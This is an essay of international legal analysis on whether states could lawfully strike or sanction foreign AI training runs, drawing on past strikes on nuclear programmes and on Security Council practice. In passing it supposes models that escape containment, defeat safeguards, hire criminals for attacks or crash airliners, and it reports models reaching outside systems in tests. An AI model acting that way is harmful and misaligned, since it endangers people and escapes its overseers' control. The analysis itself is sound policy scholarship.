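The recognition that private groups can commit armed attacks does not easily extend to machines. Al-Qaeda had leaders who planned its attacks, and states had long treated armed bands as capable of fighting. States have no comparable practice for AI. Calling the model the attacker would also leave the main legal difficulty in place, because the responding state would still be bombing a data centre in another state's territory, and the people in and around the data centre might have done nothing wrong.

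A state may shut down a rogue model on its own territory without claiming self-defence. It may also act abroad if the host state consents, and a government that has lost control of a model might welcome the help. Without consent, the state might plead that it faced an emergency and had no other choice. But under the Articles, such a plea cannot justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression.

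An attacker would be easier to identify in law if the model worked through people. Suppose it paid a criminal gang to blow up power stations, and the gang never learned who had hired it. The victim would then face an organised group of people using explosives, and the arguments about private groups would apply to the gang, even though the model had planned the operation.

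## Could training be the imminent threat of a later attack?

A government that accepts that training is not an armed attack can still claim that an attack will follow and that it must bomb the data centre first. To support this claim, it must say who is going to attack, what the attack will consist of and why it cannot wait. Saying that superintelligence is imminent does not establish any of this, because finishing a model is not an armed attack. An imminent hurricane that may kill thousands does not give anyone a right of self-defence either.

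States that accept anticipatory self-defence usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 during a raid on Canadian rebels and their supporters. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". D'Alessandra (2026) explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that lawyers now read imminence in two ways. On the "temporal" reading, the attack must be about to begin. On the "contextual" reading, the defender must be facing its last chance to avert the attack, which may pass well before the attack begins.

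The contextual reading changes when a state may act, but there must still be an attack to avert. The same is true of the best-known appeal to common sense in this debate. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* quotes the lawyer Thomas Franck, who thought it absurd that states must always await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike". Franck's argument helps a state that knows a strike is coming, but not a state that knows only that its rival will soon be able to strike.

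No state has openly bombed a data centre to stop a training run, so the closest examples of state practice are strikes on nuclear programmes.

### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, fourteen Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, which France was helping Iraq to build. The raid killed four people and took place before the reactor's uranium fuel was loaded. Israel reported the raid to the Security Council the next day, saying that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target (Ruys 2018, *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*).

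Israel claimed self-defence under Article 51. It argued that a state need not suffer a first and possibly fatal blow, and that the meaning of "armed attack" had to reflect the speed and power of nuclear weapons. It pointed out that Iraq refused to recognise Israel and considered itself at war with it. Israel said it struck when it did because the reactor would soon go "hot", and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

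A government could make a similar argument about AI. Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to places that no foreign air force can find, so the last chance to destroy the model is while it is still in one data centre. But in both cases, the state considering a strike is about to lose its chance to prevent a capability, which is not the same as losing its chance to prevent an attack. Israel itself acknowledged that Iraq could not have had nuclear weapons before 1985.

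Every state that spoke in the UN debates condemned the raid, though for different reasons. China and Mexico said that no armed attack had occurred. The United Kingdom seemed to accept some anticipatory self-defence, but found "no instant or overwhelming necessity" for it here. Sweden warned that Israel's interpretation could extend self-defence "almost limitlessly" to every conceivable future danger. Israel's claim therefore failed on both strict and more permissive readings of Article 51.

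The United States gave the mildest rebuke, mainly criticising Israel for not exhausting peaceful means. But according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the United States also held that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not in itself enough to justify defensive force. If that is right, proof that a foreign model could defeat every army in the world would not be enough to justify bombing it.

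On 19 June, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in the future and recognised every state's right to develop its economy and industry for peaceful purposes.

Israel had an unusually weak factual case for bombing Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had not found that Iraq was diverting nuclear material to weapons. No comparable agency inspects AI laboratories, so a government that bombed one might be harder to contradict, but it would also have less reliable evidence of its own.

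Most lawyers did not think the legality of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor depended on whether Iraq wanted a bomb. Ruys argues that even if Iraq had been close to getting one, developing a weapon is not the same as an imminent attack. Nydell accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, but found the raid unlawful because Israel had acted to stop Iraq from gaining political and military power. Even D'Amato, whose *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* questioned the scholarly consensus, dismissed the plea of anticipatory self-defence. Ruys also quotes William Taft, an American government lawyer who defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq but wrote that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it".

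One of Ruys's reasons may be weaker for AI. States mostly acquire nuclear weapons to deter attacks or shift the balance of power, because any leader who used one first would expect massive retaliation. A model that could disable rivals' weapons might remove the fear of retaliation, so other states would have more reason to expect its owner to use the model. They would still need evidence that the owner had decided to use it.

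### An unexplained strike in Syria

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States later said that the building was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, which Syria denied. Israel did not send the Security Council a claim of self-defence and did not publicly admit the strike until 2018. Syria complained, but the Council took no action and few other governments protested.

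Senaratne and Mahingoda write in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the Osirak and Al-Kibar strikes helped make force against suspected weapons programmes seem normal. That may be true politically, but Al-Kibar is a weak legal precedent because Israel made no legal claim that other states could accept. A government that secretly sabotaged a training run would set an equally weak precedent, even if nobody objected.

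### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked more than 100 sites in Iran, including nuclear facilities, missile factories and command posts, L'Orient Today reported. Israel also targeted leading figures in the nuclear programme. Nine days later, the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, attached a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, to *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). Sa'ar's letter set out the legal case for Israel's operation against Iran, calling Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an "existential and imminent threat". He wrote that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on nuclear weapons and that the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its inspection obligations. He added that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at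 Israel in 2024 and that its supreme leader had recently said Israel must be "eradicated". Sa'ar called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

The letter uses "imminent" for two different dangers. The first was further missile attacks by Iran, an identifiable state with a record of such attacks, and by the armed groups it supports. The second was that Iran would acquire a nuclear weapon. Even if Iran was about to acquire one, it would still have had to decide to use it before there was a nuclear attack.

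The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) justified the American strikes on Iran mainly as collective self-defence of Israel, and said they aimed to stop Iran from "obtaining and using" a nuclear weapon. It offered no evidence that Iran planned to use one, but argued from Iran's record that it would be "catastrophically dangerous to assume" that Iran would not. The same could be said of a powerful AI model in the hands of almost any hostile government, so if assuming future use were enough, nobody would need to prove a decision to attack.

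States and lawyers had united against the 1981 strike, but they were divided over these. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China, Russia and many Muslim-majority countries condemned its attack. D'Alessandra reports that experts disagreed about whether the facts met even the more permissive, contextual test. Senaratne and Mahingoda regard the Israeli operation as part of a trend in which states present speculative dangers as imminent ones, and note that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was actively producing nuclear weapons. Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The comparison with 1981 is imperfect because inspectors had vouched for Iraq then, but a state does not attack anyone by breaking its promises to inspectors.

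### The claim that the war never ended

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck its missile forces. In the following weeks, they struck more of its nuclear programme. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), listed attacks on a heavy water plant and a uranium processing site on 27 March, and again invoked Resolution 487.

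The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the operation as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". It added that any analysis of imminence had to consider Iran's decades of hostile conduct and the dangers of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles in its hands. In April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, wrote in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that a state that has lawfully begun to defend itself need not show that a new attack is imminent before each later operation, as long as the conflict continues. He regarded the June 2025 ceasefire as only a pause for negotiations.

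The argument is old. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* defended the Osirak raid by arguing that Iraq, by its own choice, was still at war with Israel.

Just Security replies that an armed conflict is not an armed attack. Capturing a single enemy soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict, and a state that started one unlawfully gains no right to continue it. Russia, for example, could not justify its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by pointing to the conflict it had begun in 2014. President Trump had also declared an "Official END" to the 2025 war. In an earlier analysis, Just Security found no ongoing hostilities between the United States and Iran before 28 February, so the attack needed its own justification.

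Two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, considered the imminence of the nuclear threat an important factor in judging the 2025 strikes. D'Alessandra quotes their view that the case was weaker in 2026, partly because the earlier strikes had set Iran's programme back. Similarly, if a first act of sabotage delayed a rival's AI model by two years, the attacker would find it harder to argue that it had no time to try anything but a second.

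The idea of a continuing conflict does not apply to the AI race, because the United States and China are not fighting each other. A government might claim that years of cyber intrusions amount to a single long attack, but that argument depends on an earlier armed attack, and Martynova found that no cyber operation had yet qualified as one. If two states were at war, lawyers would ask whether the data centre was a lawful military target, which does not depend on whether training a model is an attack.

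Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, briefly offered another justification. He said the United States had acted first because Israel was going to strike Iran anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich answered that a state involved in a planned attack cannot pre-empt the response to it, and must first withdraw from the plan. The same argument applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state threatens to sabotage a rival's data centre and the rival prepares to hit back, those preparations do not entitle the first state to strike.

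Governments reacted much more cautiously to the 2026 attack than they had to Osirak. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, France, Germany and the United Kingdom called on Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them. The Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation against its neighbours in Resolution 2817, which 136 countries co-sponsored (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression*, 2026). The United States could have vetoed any resolution against its own strikes.

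The Center for International Policy thinks the allies' responses legitimise attacks on capabilities that a state is only expected to develop. The responses certainly reduce the consequences for states that carry out such attacks. But governments that avoid discussing the law have not clearly accepted a new rule. Nor did the United States ask them to accept a wider definition of imminence, since it said it was not relying on imminence.

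### Proposals to loosen imminence

Rubinstein argued that the definition should be wider for nuclear weapons. In his view, a state cannot be required to wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to defend its people may come before that government obtains the weapon. He would weigh the weapon's destructive power, the means of delivering it, the hostile state's conduct and public threats, and the likelihood of a later chance to act. He cited principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012, though these were written for attacks by armed groups, not states.

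Others have made similar proposals. Kaplan, one of the few academics to support the Osirak raid, conceded that no Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent but thought the danger to Israel's existence was grave enough to justify the raid. In 2002, the Bush administration claimed a right to act against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". It based its case for invading Iraq in 2003 largely on suspected stocks of chemical and biological weapons, which investigators later found did not exist.

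These proposals address a weakness in the strict test, which is of little use against an attack that comes without warning. The months of training might be a country's only chance to protect itself from a superintelligence.

But not every factor on Rubinstein's list is evidence that an attack is coming. Evidence about the hostile state's plans might show that, but the weapon's power shows only how terrible an attack would be, and a closing window for action shows only why waiting is risky. A rule that still required a planned attack, but relaxed how soon it had to come, would be a modest extension of the contextual reading. Allowing force against any hostile state with a sufficiently dangerous weapon would go further, because it would no longer require an attack at all.

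Grimal and Pollard discuss AI that forecasts an attack rather than AI that is itself the danger. They would let a sufficiently reliable system authorise action against a grave attack that is still years away. The system would first have to identify an unlawful threat that a rival will be able and willing to carry out. It would then judge whether force would be necessary on the predicted date of the attack. If it calculated in 2021 that force would be the only option left in 2029, its owner could act in 2021. Finally, the system would have to check that the targets were lawful and consider the aftermath, including whether the rival could rebuild.

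Grimal and Pollard test the idea on two imaginary nuclear powers, Hegemone and Europa. Hegemone's leader wants world dominance in emerging technologies, and its government calls Europa an enemy the world would "be best rid of". Hegemone probes Europa's networks with cyberattacks, masses troops on a nearby island and says it is only holding an exercise. This resembles the dominance case, but with much more evidence of hostility. Grimal and Pollard still conclude that using force would probably be unlawful for Europa under present law, because it could not identify the coming attack precisely and still had time to consider other options.

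Under their proposal, Europa could act if its system found that an attack was otherwise inevitable. By action they mainly mean propaganda campaigns, including ones that provoke others to use force against Hegemone. They leave open whether a machine should also authorise direct force.

The proposal rightly requires a forecast of a particular attack by a particular state, but its treatment of necessity is less convincing. Even if force will be the only option in 2029, a state acting in 2021 has eight years to negotiate, build defences or go to the Security Council. The forecasts would also be hard to trust. Once a state had prevented the predicted attack, nobody could check whether it would have happened, and Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that rival systems might try to deceive each other. A forecast about a model in training would be even harder to trust, because the model's own developers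 do not know what it will be able to do.

### Capability without limits

The Center for International Policy objects that a right to strike anticipated capabilities "has no limiting principle", because it could be used against any state that a powerful neighbour thinks might one day become dangerous. Advanced AI models are useful for cyber operations and weapons design, and the states that lead in AI are often rivals. If dangerous capability and a record of hostility were enough to justify a strike, the United States and China could lawfully bomb each other's data centres. Each would know that the other had this right, and so would have a reason to strike first.

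Two states cannot both be acting in lawful self-defence against each other, because a state has no right to defend itself against another's lawful self-defence. The requirement of an identifiable attack usually prevents both sides from being in the right at once. It also lets outsiders check a state's claim by asking for evidence of an order or a deployment, whereas they can hardly refute a government's belief that a rival may become too powerful.

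Supporters of a looser test can answer that a state might obey the present rule and lose everything. That risk is serious, but a looser rule would lead to mistaken wars, as the invasion of Iraq shows. Governments also know much less about their rivals' unfinished AI models than they think they know about their rivals' weapons stocks.

### Evidence in the dominance case

In the dominance case, an identifiable state has declared its purpose but not when or how it will attack, or perhaps even whom. To justify a strike, a rival would need evidence that the state had decided to attack it, ideally an order to use the model against it on a set date or after a triggering event. The rival would also need test results showing that the model could do what the order required. Instructions to military units to act when the rival's radar failed would also help.

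The table compares the two readings of imminence with the looser rule that capability and hostility are enough, which is not existing law.

| What the rival can prove | Temporal reading | Contextual reading | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders boast of overpowering their rivals, and training is half finished | Not imminent | Not imminent | Force allowed |
| The leaders have ordered an attack on the rival when the model is ready, in about eight months | Not imminent | Probably not imminent, because there is time to try other means | Force allowed |
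| The same order stands, the model already works in tests, and next week the state will copy it to hidden sites for an attack a month later | Probably not imminent | Imminent, if nothing short of force could stop the attack | Force allowed |
| Operators are connecting the finished model to the rival's air-defence networks, with orders to disable them tonight | Imminent | Imminent | Force allowed |

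The third row is the strongest case for striking during training, because copying the model would end the rival's last chance to stop an attack that the state's leaders have already ordered. Without that order, copying would only end the rival's chance to stop the state from having the model, which is the position Israel was in when it struck Osirak.

Such evidence would probably come from secret intelligence, and a government might not want to publish it. But a state that claims self-defence has to justify itself to the Security Council, and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, other states are unlikely to accept a claim about hidden weapons without proof.

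### Danger without an attack in the accident case

In the accident case, a model's imminent escape is not yet an imminent armed attack, however many people it might kill, because nobody has decided to attack another country and no state is responsible for what the company does. This is true even if engineers have excellent evidence that a disaster is close, such as three escape attempts in a week and failing safeguards.

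Loosening the imminence requirement would not help much in the accident case, because most of the proposals would let states act earlier but still assume an attacker. Rubinstein's factors include a hostile state's conduct and threats, and Grimal and Pollard's test begins with an unlawful threat of force. A company that wants to sell software has made no such threat.

The answer might differ if the model belonged to a government laboratory. Suppose the laboratory's staff knew that the model would escape within hours and almost certainly crash airliners in a neighbouring country, and their government refused to shut it down. If an armed attack does not require hostile intent, the neighbouring country could argue that one was imminent, because it could identify the responsible state, the coming harm and the reason it could not wait. But it would need to know far more about the model than anyone,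 including the developers, usually knows during training.

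## When has the Security Council called a weapons programme a threat to peace?

A government that cannot show an attack is coming can still take its evidence to the Security Council, which may act against a threat to the peace. The Council has called the spread of weapons such a threat when nobody was about to use them, and has even said the same of a disease.

### How a finding works

Under Article 39, the Council's members vote on whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. They can find a breach of the peace once fighting has started, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but a threat to the peace can exist long before then. The Charter's drafters left the term "threat to the peace" undefined because they expected the causes of war to change in ways they could not predict.

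The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* distinguishes findings about particular countries, such as those in civil wars, from findings about "potential or generic threats", such as terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most resolutions do not mention Article 39. The Council usually describes a threat and then declares that it is acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains Articles 39 to 51.

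The Council can find a threat to the peace under Article 39 without finding that anyone has attacked, broken the law or meant any harm. Article 39 can set a lower bar than Article 51 because a government has to persuade at least eight other members before the Council acts.

De la Serna Galván notes that the Charter sets no explicit limits on how the Council interprets "threat to the peace", but argues that it must follow the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties and respect the UN's purposes and principles. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 1995, in an early ruling in the *Tadić* case. These limits are loose, and no international court has overturned a Council finding that a threat to the peace exists.

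### Weapons programmes since 1991

Arms control has been on the Council's agenda longer than any other theme, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council's Role in Disarmament and Arms Control*. In its main decisions on weapons of mass destruction since the Cold War, the Council has objected to different things and used different degrees of legal power.

| Decision | What the Council objected to | Did it find a threat to the peace? | Charter basis |
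|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 687 (1991), Iraq | Possession of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles; development of nuclear weapons | Not separately; it had already found a breach of the peace in 1990 | Chapter VII |
| Presidential statement (January 1992) | Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Yes, in general | None; the statement was not binding |
| Resolution 1172 (1998), India and Pakistan | Testing, which it condemned, and further development | Only in general, by repeating the 1992 finding on spread | None cited |
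| Resolution 1540 (2004), all states | Spread, especially to private groups | Yes, in general | Chapter VII |
| Resolution 1696 (2006), Iran | Development of uranium enrichment | Not expressly | Article 40 |
| Resolution 1718 (2006), North Korea | Testing, which it condemned, and the whole nuclear weapons programme | Yes, about North Korea | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 |
| Resolution 1737 (2006), Iran | Continued enrichment and work on heavy water | Not expressly | Article 41 |
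| Resolution 2231 (2015), Iran | Nuclear work beyond agreed limits | Not expressly | Article 41 for its binding parts |

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to let inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up nuclear weapons development, including research facilities. The Council can therefore forbid one state to do the early work on a weapon, even though states are otherwise largely free to arm. But the resolution is a weak precedent for a state that has attacked nobody, because Iraq had just invaded a neighbour and had used chemical weapons before.

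The 1992 statement was much broader. The leaders of the Council's members declared that the spread of all weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace, and promised to work against the spread of technology for researching or producing them. They also recognised that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological problems could threaten peace.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty banning nuclear tests, so the tests didn't violate either treaty. The Council still unanimously condemned them and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons. It imposed no sanctions, and both countries kept their arsenals.

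North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council found a clear threat to the peace, ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and banned sales of heavy arms and luxury goods to it. After more tests and missile launches, later resolutions banned its coal exports and capped its fuel imports. North Korea had nevertheless carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017.

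Iran is the closest of these cases to an AI training run, because the Council intervened in a programme with civilian uses before anyone had shown that there was a weapon. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and more highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Iran said its programme was peaceful, but inspectors could not confirm this. In July 2006 the Council cited the risk of proliferation and ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, including research and development. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Lawyers generally treat those sanctions as implying a finding of a threat to peace, because the Council needs such a finding before it can impose them.

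A government worried about a foreign training run could ask the Council for the same kind of order, suspending the run until outsiders had examined it. It would have less evidence to offer, because no international agency inspects AI laboratories. In Iran's case, inspectors had reported that the country had hidden nuclear work from them.

Resolution 2231 endorsed a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes on 19 September, and the three governments say the sanctions returned just over a week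 later. Iran, China and Russia called the return invalid, partly because the European governments had not first completed the agreement's procedure for settling disputes.

In Resolution 1540, the Council required every state to outlaw the development or possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "non-state actors" and to control related materials and exports. The resolution may be an imperfect model for regulating the accident case, because its definition of a non-state actor leaves out anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. An AI company is a non-state actor in the ordinary sense, but if an AI resolution used the same definition, a government might exempt its companies by licensing them.

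### Ebola, a threat without an enemy

In September 2014, the Council unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The disease had killed more than 2,500 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. No government had released the virus, and the Council accused nobody of breaking the law.

In Resolution 2177, the Council asked states to send medical staff and supplies and to lift border closures isolating the affected countries. It did not cite Chapter VII or threaten sanctions, which would have made little sense against an illness. Its members also worried about war, because the outbreak could have caused unrest that undid years of peacebuilding in Liberia and Sierra Leone, which were still recovering from civil wars.

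A misaligned model might likewise do harm that no government wanted, and governments might blame one another for it. A claim of self-defence fails in the accident case because there is no attacker, but the Council could still find a threat to the peace under Article 39. It could also offer help. The *UNSC Conflict Management Handbook* (2023) lists health emergency response among the operations the UN can run, along with the inspection and destruction of weapons of mass destruction. A runaway model might call for elements of both, with experts helping to trace its copies and inspectors checking that its developer had deleted the original.

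Ebola was already killing people when the Council acted, but the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. The Council has accepted predictions about nuclear weapons, but the effects of those weapons were well known. It has been warier of slow or uncertain dangers. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made the security risks of climate change a regular part of the Council's work. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

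### The Council's debates on AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Another speaker warned that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private-sector actors", according to the United Nations.

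According to the UN Security Council's official record, members met again in December 2024 under the broad agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". They also met in September 2025, when Britain's David Lammy told them that the world was about to be "flooded with super-powerful AI". Members still had "diverging views" about whether such dangers were the Council's business, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, describes a December 2025 statement on AI and international security that only four of the fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, joined.

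The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026. France, which held the presidency, called it after a series of incidents that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during tests.

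Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat, one that none of its members would choose" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He also called the dangers "real and imminent". The Council can consider such a warning as evidence under Article 39, though it does not show that an armed attack is imminent.

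The company executives asked for practical measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to check what models can do, common safety tests, and notice of serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted common standards and rapid incident reports. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face agreed that companies should disclose more, but warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions.

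France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons more accessible (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The argument is cautious, because the Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace. It applies much better to a model that helps terrorists to make a virus than to one that might escape and act on its own.

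The United States opposed any new global structure to constrain AI. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and criticised technological blocs and "digital hegemony". Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, Xinhua reported. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported global standards and planned to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies.

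When the Council discussed technology and conflict again on 24 November, Fu asked members to protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). That would be a natural objection to a finding that AI training threatens peace. Poorer countries might also suspect that a broad finding was meant to preserve the leading states' advantage in AI, much as the Council has restricted other countries' nuclear weapons while its permanent members keep their own.

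### Could the Council make such a finding?

Nothing in the Charter prevents the Council from finding that a training run threatens the peace. In the dominance case, it could cite the state's announcement and the risk that frightened rivals would attack first. In the accident case, it could cite the model's escapes during testing and the developer's failure to contain them. It could also make a general finding about all training above a certain level of danger, as it did about the spread of nuclear weapons.

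The Council would find it harder to write a general finding about AI. Its members knew what they meant by a nuclear weapon in 1992, but states have not agreed on what makes a model dangerous. The amount of computation used to train a model is fairly easy to measure but only roughly indicates what the model can do. A finding based on test results would be more precise but might come too late to stop the training.

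New York University's Center on International Cooperation thinks the Council is poorly prepared for these decisions. Its report *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical experts and has not worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39. It also says the Council was designed for cases where it is clear who did what, which AI may obscure. That is a serious problem when members want to punish someone, but they can recognise a danger without assigning blame, as they did with Ebola.

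### The two leading AI states hold vetoes

The United States and China are permanent members, so either could block a finding about its own companies. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on decisions under Chapter VII. Members can still hold a meeting over a permanent member's objection, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. A meeting is useful for publicising evidence, but it would not stop a training run.

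The Council could act more easily against a terrorist group, or against a state that has no veto and no permanent member protecting it. But such groups and states are the least likely to train the most capable models. Even the consensus on North Korea broke down in May 2022, when China and Russia, which had both voted for earlier sanctions, vetoed new ones after further missile launches.

A permanent member might allow a finding of a threat to peace if it feared the danger too. If the danger were an accident, Washington or Beijing might want an international order that restrained its rival as well as its own companies. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the two governments have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but it doubts that the permanent members agree enough to create even a new committee or agenda item on AI. A resolution asking states to report incidents therefore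 looks much more achievable than an order to halt training.

If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, but these recommendations are not binding. The resolution provides for recommending armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so a threat alone would not be enough. Since 2022, the Assembly has also held a debate after each veto, which makes vetoes more embarrassing but does not override them.

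A veto does not give other states the right to act in the Council's place. If it did, any failed vote could become legal grounds for war, and the states most eager to use force would decide when the Council had failed.

### What a finding permits

A finding of a threat to peace gives the Council powers, but a state that wants to use force still needs the Council's authorisation. In November 1990, for example, the Council expressly allowed states to use all necessary means to drive Iraq out of Kuwait if it had not left by mid-January.

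The United States and the United Kingdom tried to rely on that permission again in 2003, arguing that Iraq had revived it by breaking the disarmament terms of Resolution 687. Most states and lawyers rejected this argument because it let individual governments decide for the Council when to resume a war. The Council imposed its 2006 sanctions on Iran and North Korea under Article 41, which covers only measures without armed force. A state that bombed a data centre after a similar resolution on AI could not claim to be enforcing it.

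Without using force, the Council could start with provisional measures under Article 40, such as asking a developer's government to pause a training run and disconnect the model from outside networks. Under Article 41, it could then ban sales of advanced chips to the developer, freeze the company's assets or restrict its executives' travel. It could also require inspections, as it did in Iraq, or make every state regulate dangerous training on its territory, as it did for weapons in Resolution 1540. After an accident, it could set up a fund to compensate the victims. The United Nations cites a compensation fund for damage from an invasion as an example of an Article 41 measure.

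Article 48 allows the Council to direct an order to only some members, so it could require the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them to stop supplying a particular developer. If this harmed their economies, those countries could ask the Council for help under Article 50.

Sanctions would be slow to affect a developer that already had the chips it needed. An order to cut off electricity to its data centre would work faster, but the host government would have to carry it out.

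## Is dangerous training a hazardous activity instead of an attack?

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties, one on notifying other countries early of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other respond. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) mentions both in a history of the law on lawful activities that may harm other countries.

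A dangerous training run might fall under the law on hazardous activities. A worried government would need to show that the run created a serious risk abroad and that the host state had not taken proper care. It would not need to identify an attacker, a hostile purpose or a chosen victim. The government could then demand precautions, information and perhaps a pause, but this law would not allow it to bomb the data centre.

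### From a smelter to the climate

Under the no-harm rule, a state must not let activities on its territory do serious damage in other countries. Lawyers usually trace the rule to a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. According to the UN Environment Programme, the smelter's sulphur dioxide fumes damaged trees, soil and crops across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States went to arbitration, and both awards appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. A private company ran the smelter, but Canada had to make sure the damage stopped. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. Scientists could show that the fumes were killing trees,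 but nobody can yet provide such evidence for a model still in training.

The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. A government would be in a similar position if it knew that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model and said nothing while the model entered foreign hospitals' networks.

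The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, so a state must make a proper effort but does not have to succeed. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must enforce its laws with some vigilance as well as pass them. The Court found that Uruguay had authorised the mills without first informing Argentina, as a treaty required. But Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, and the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the one mill already built.

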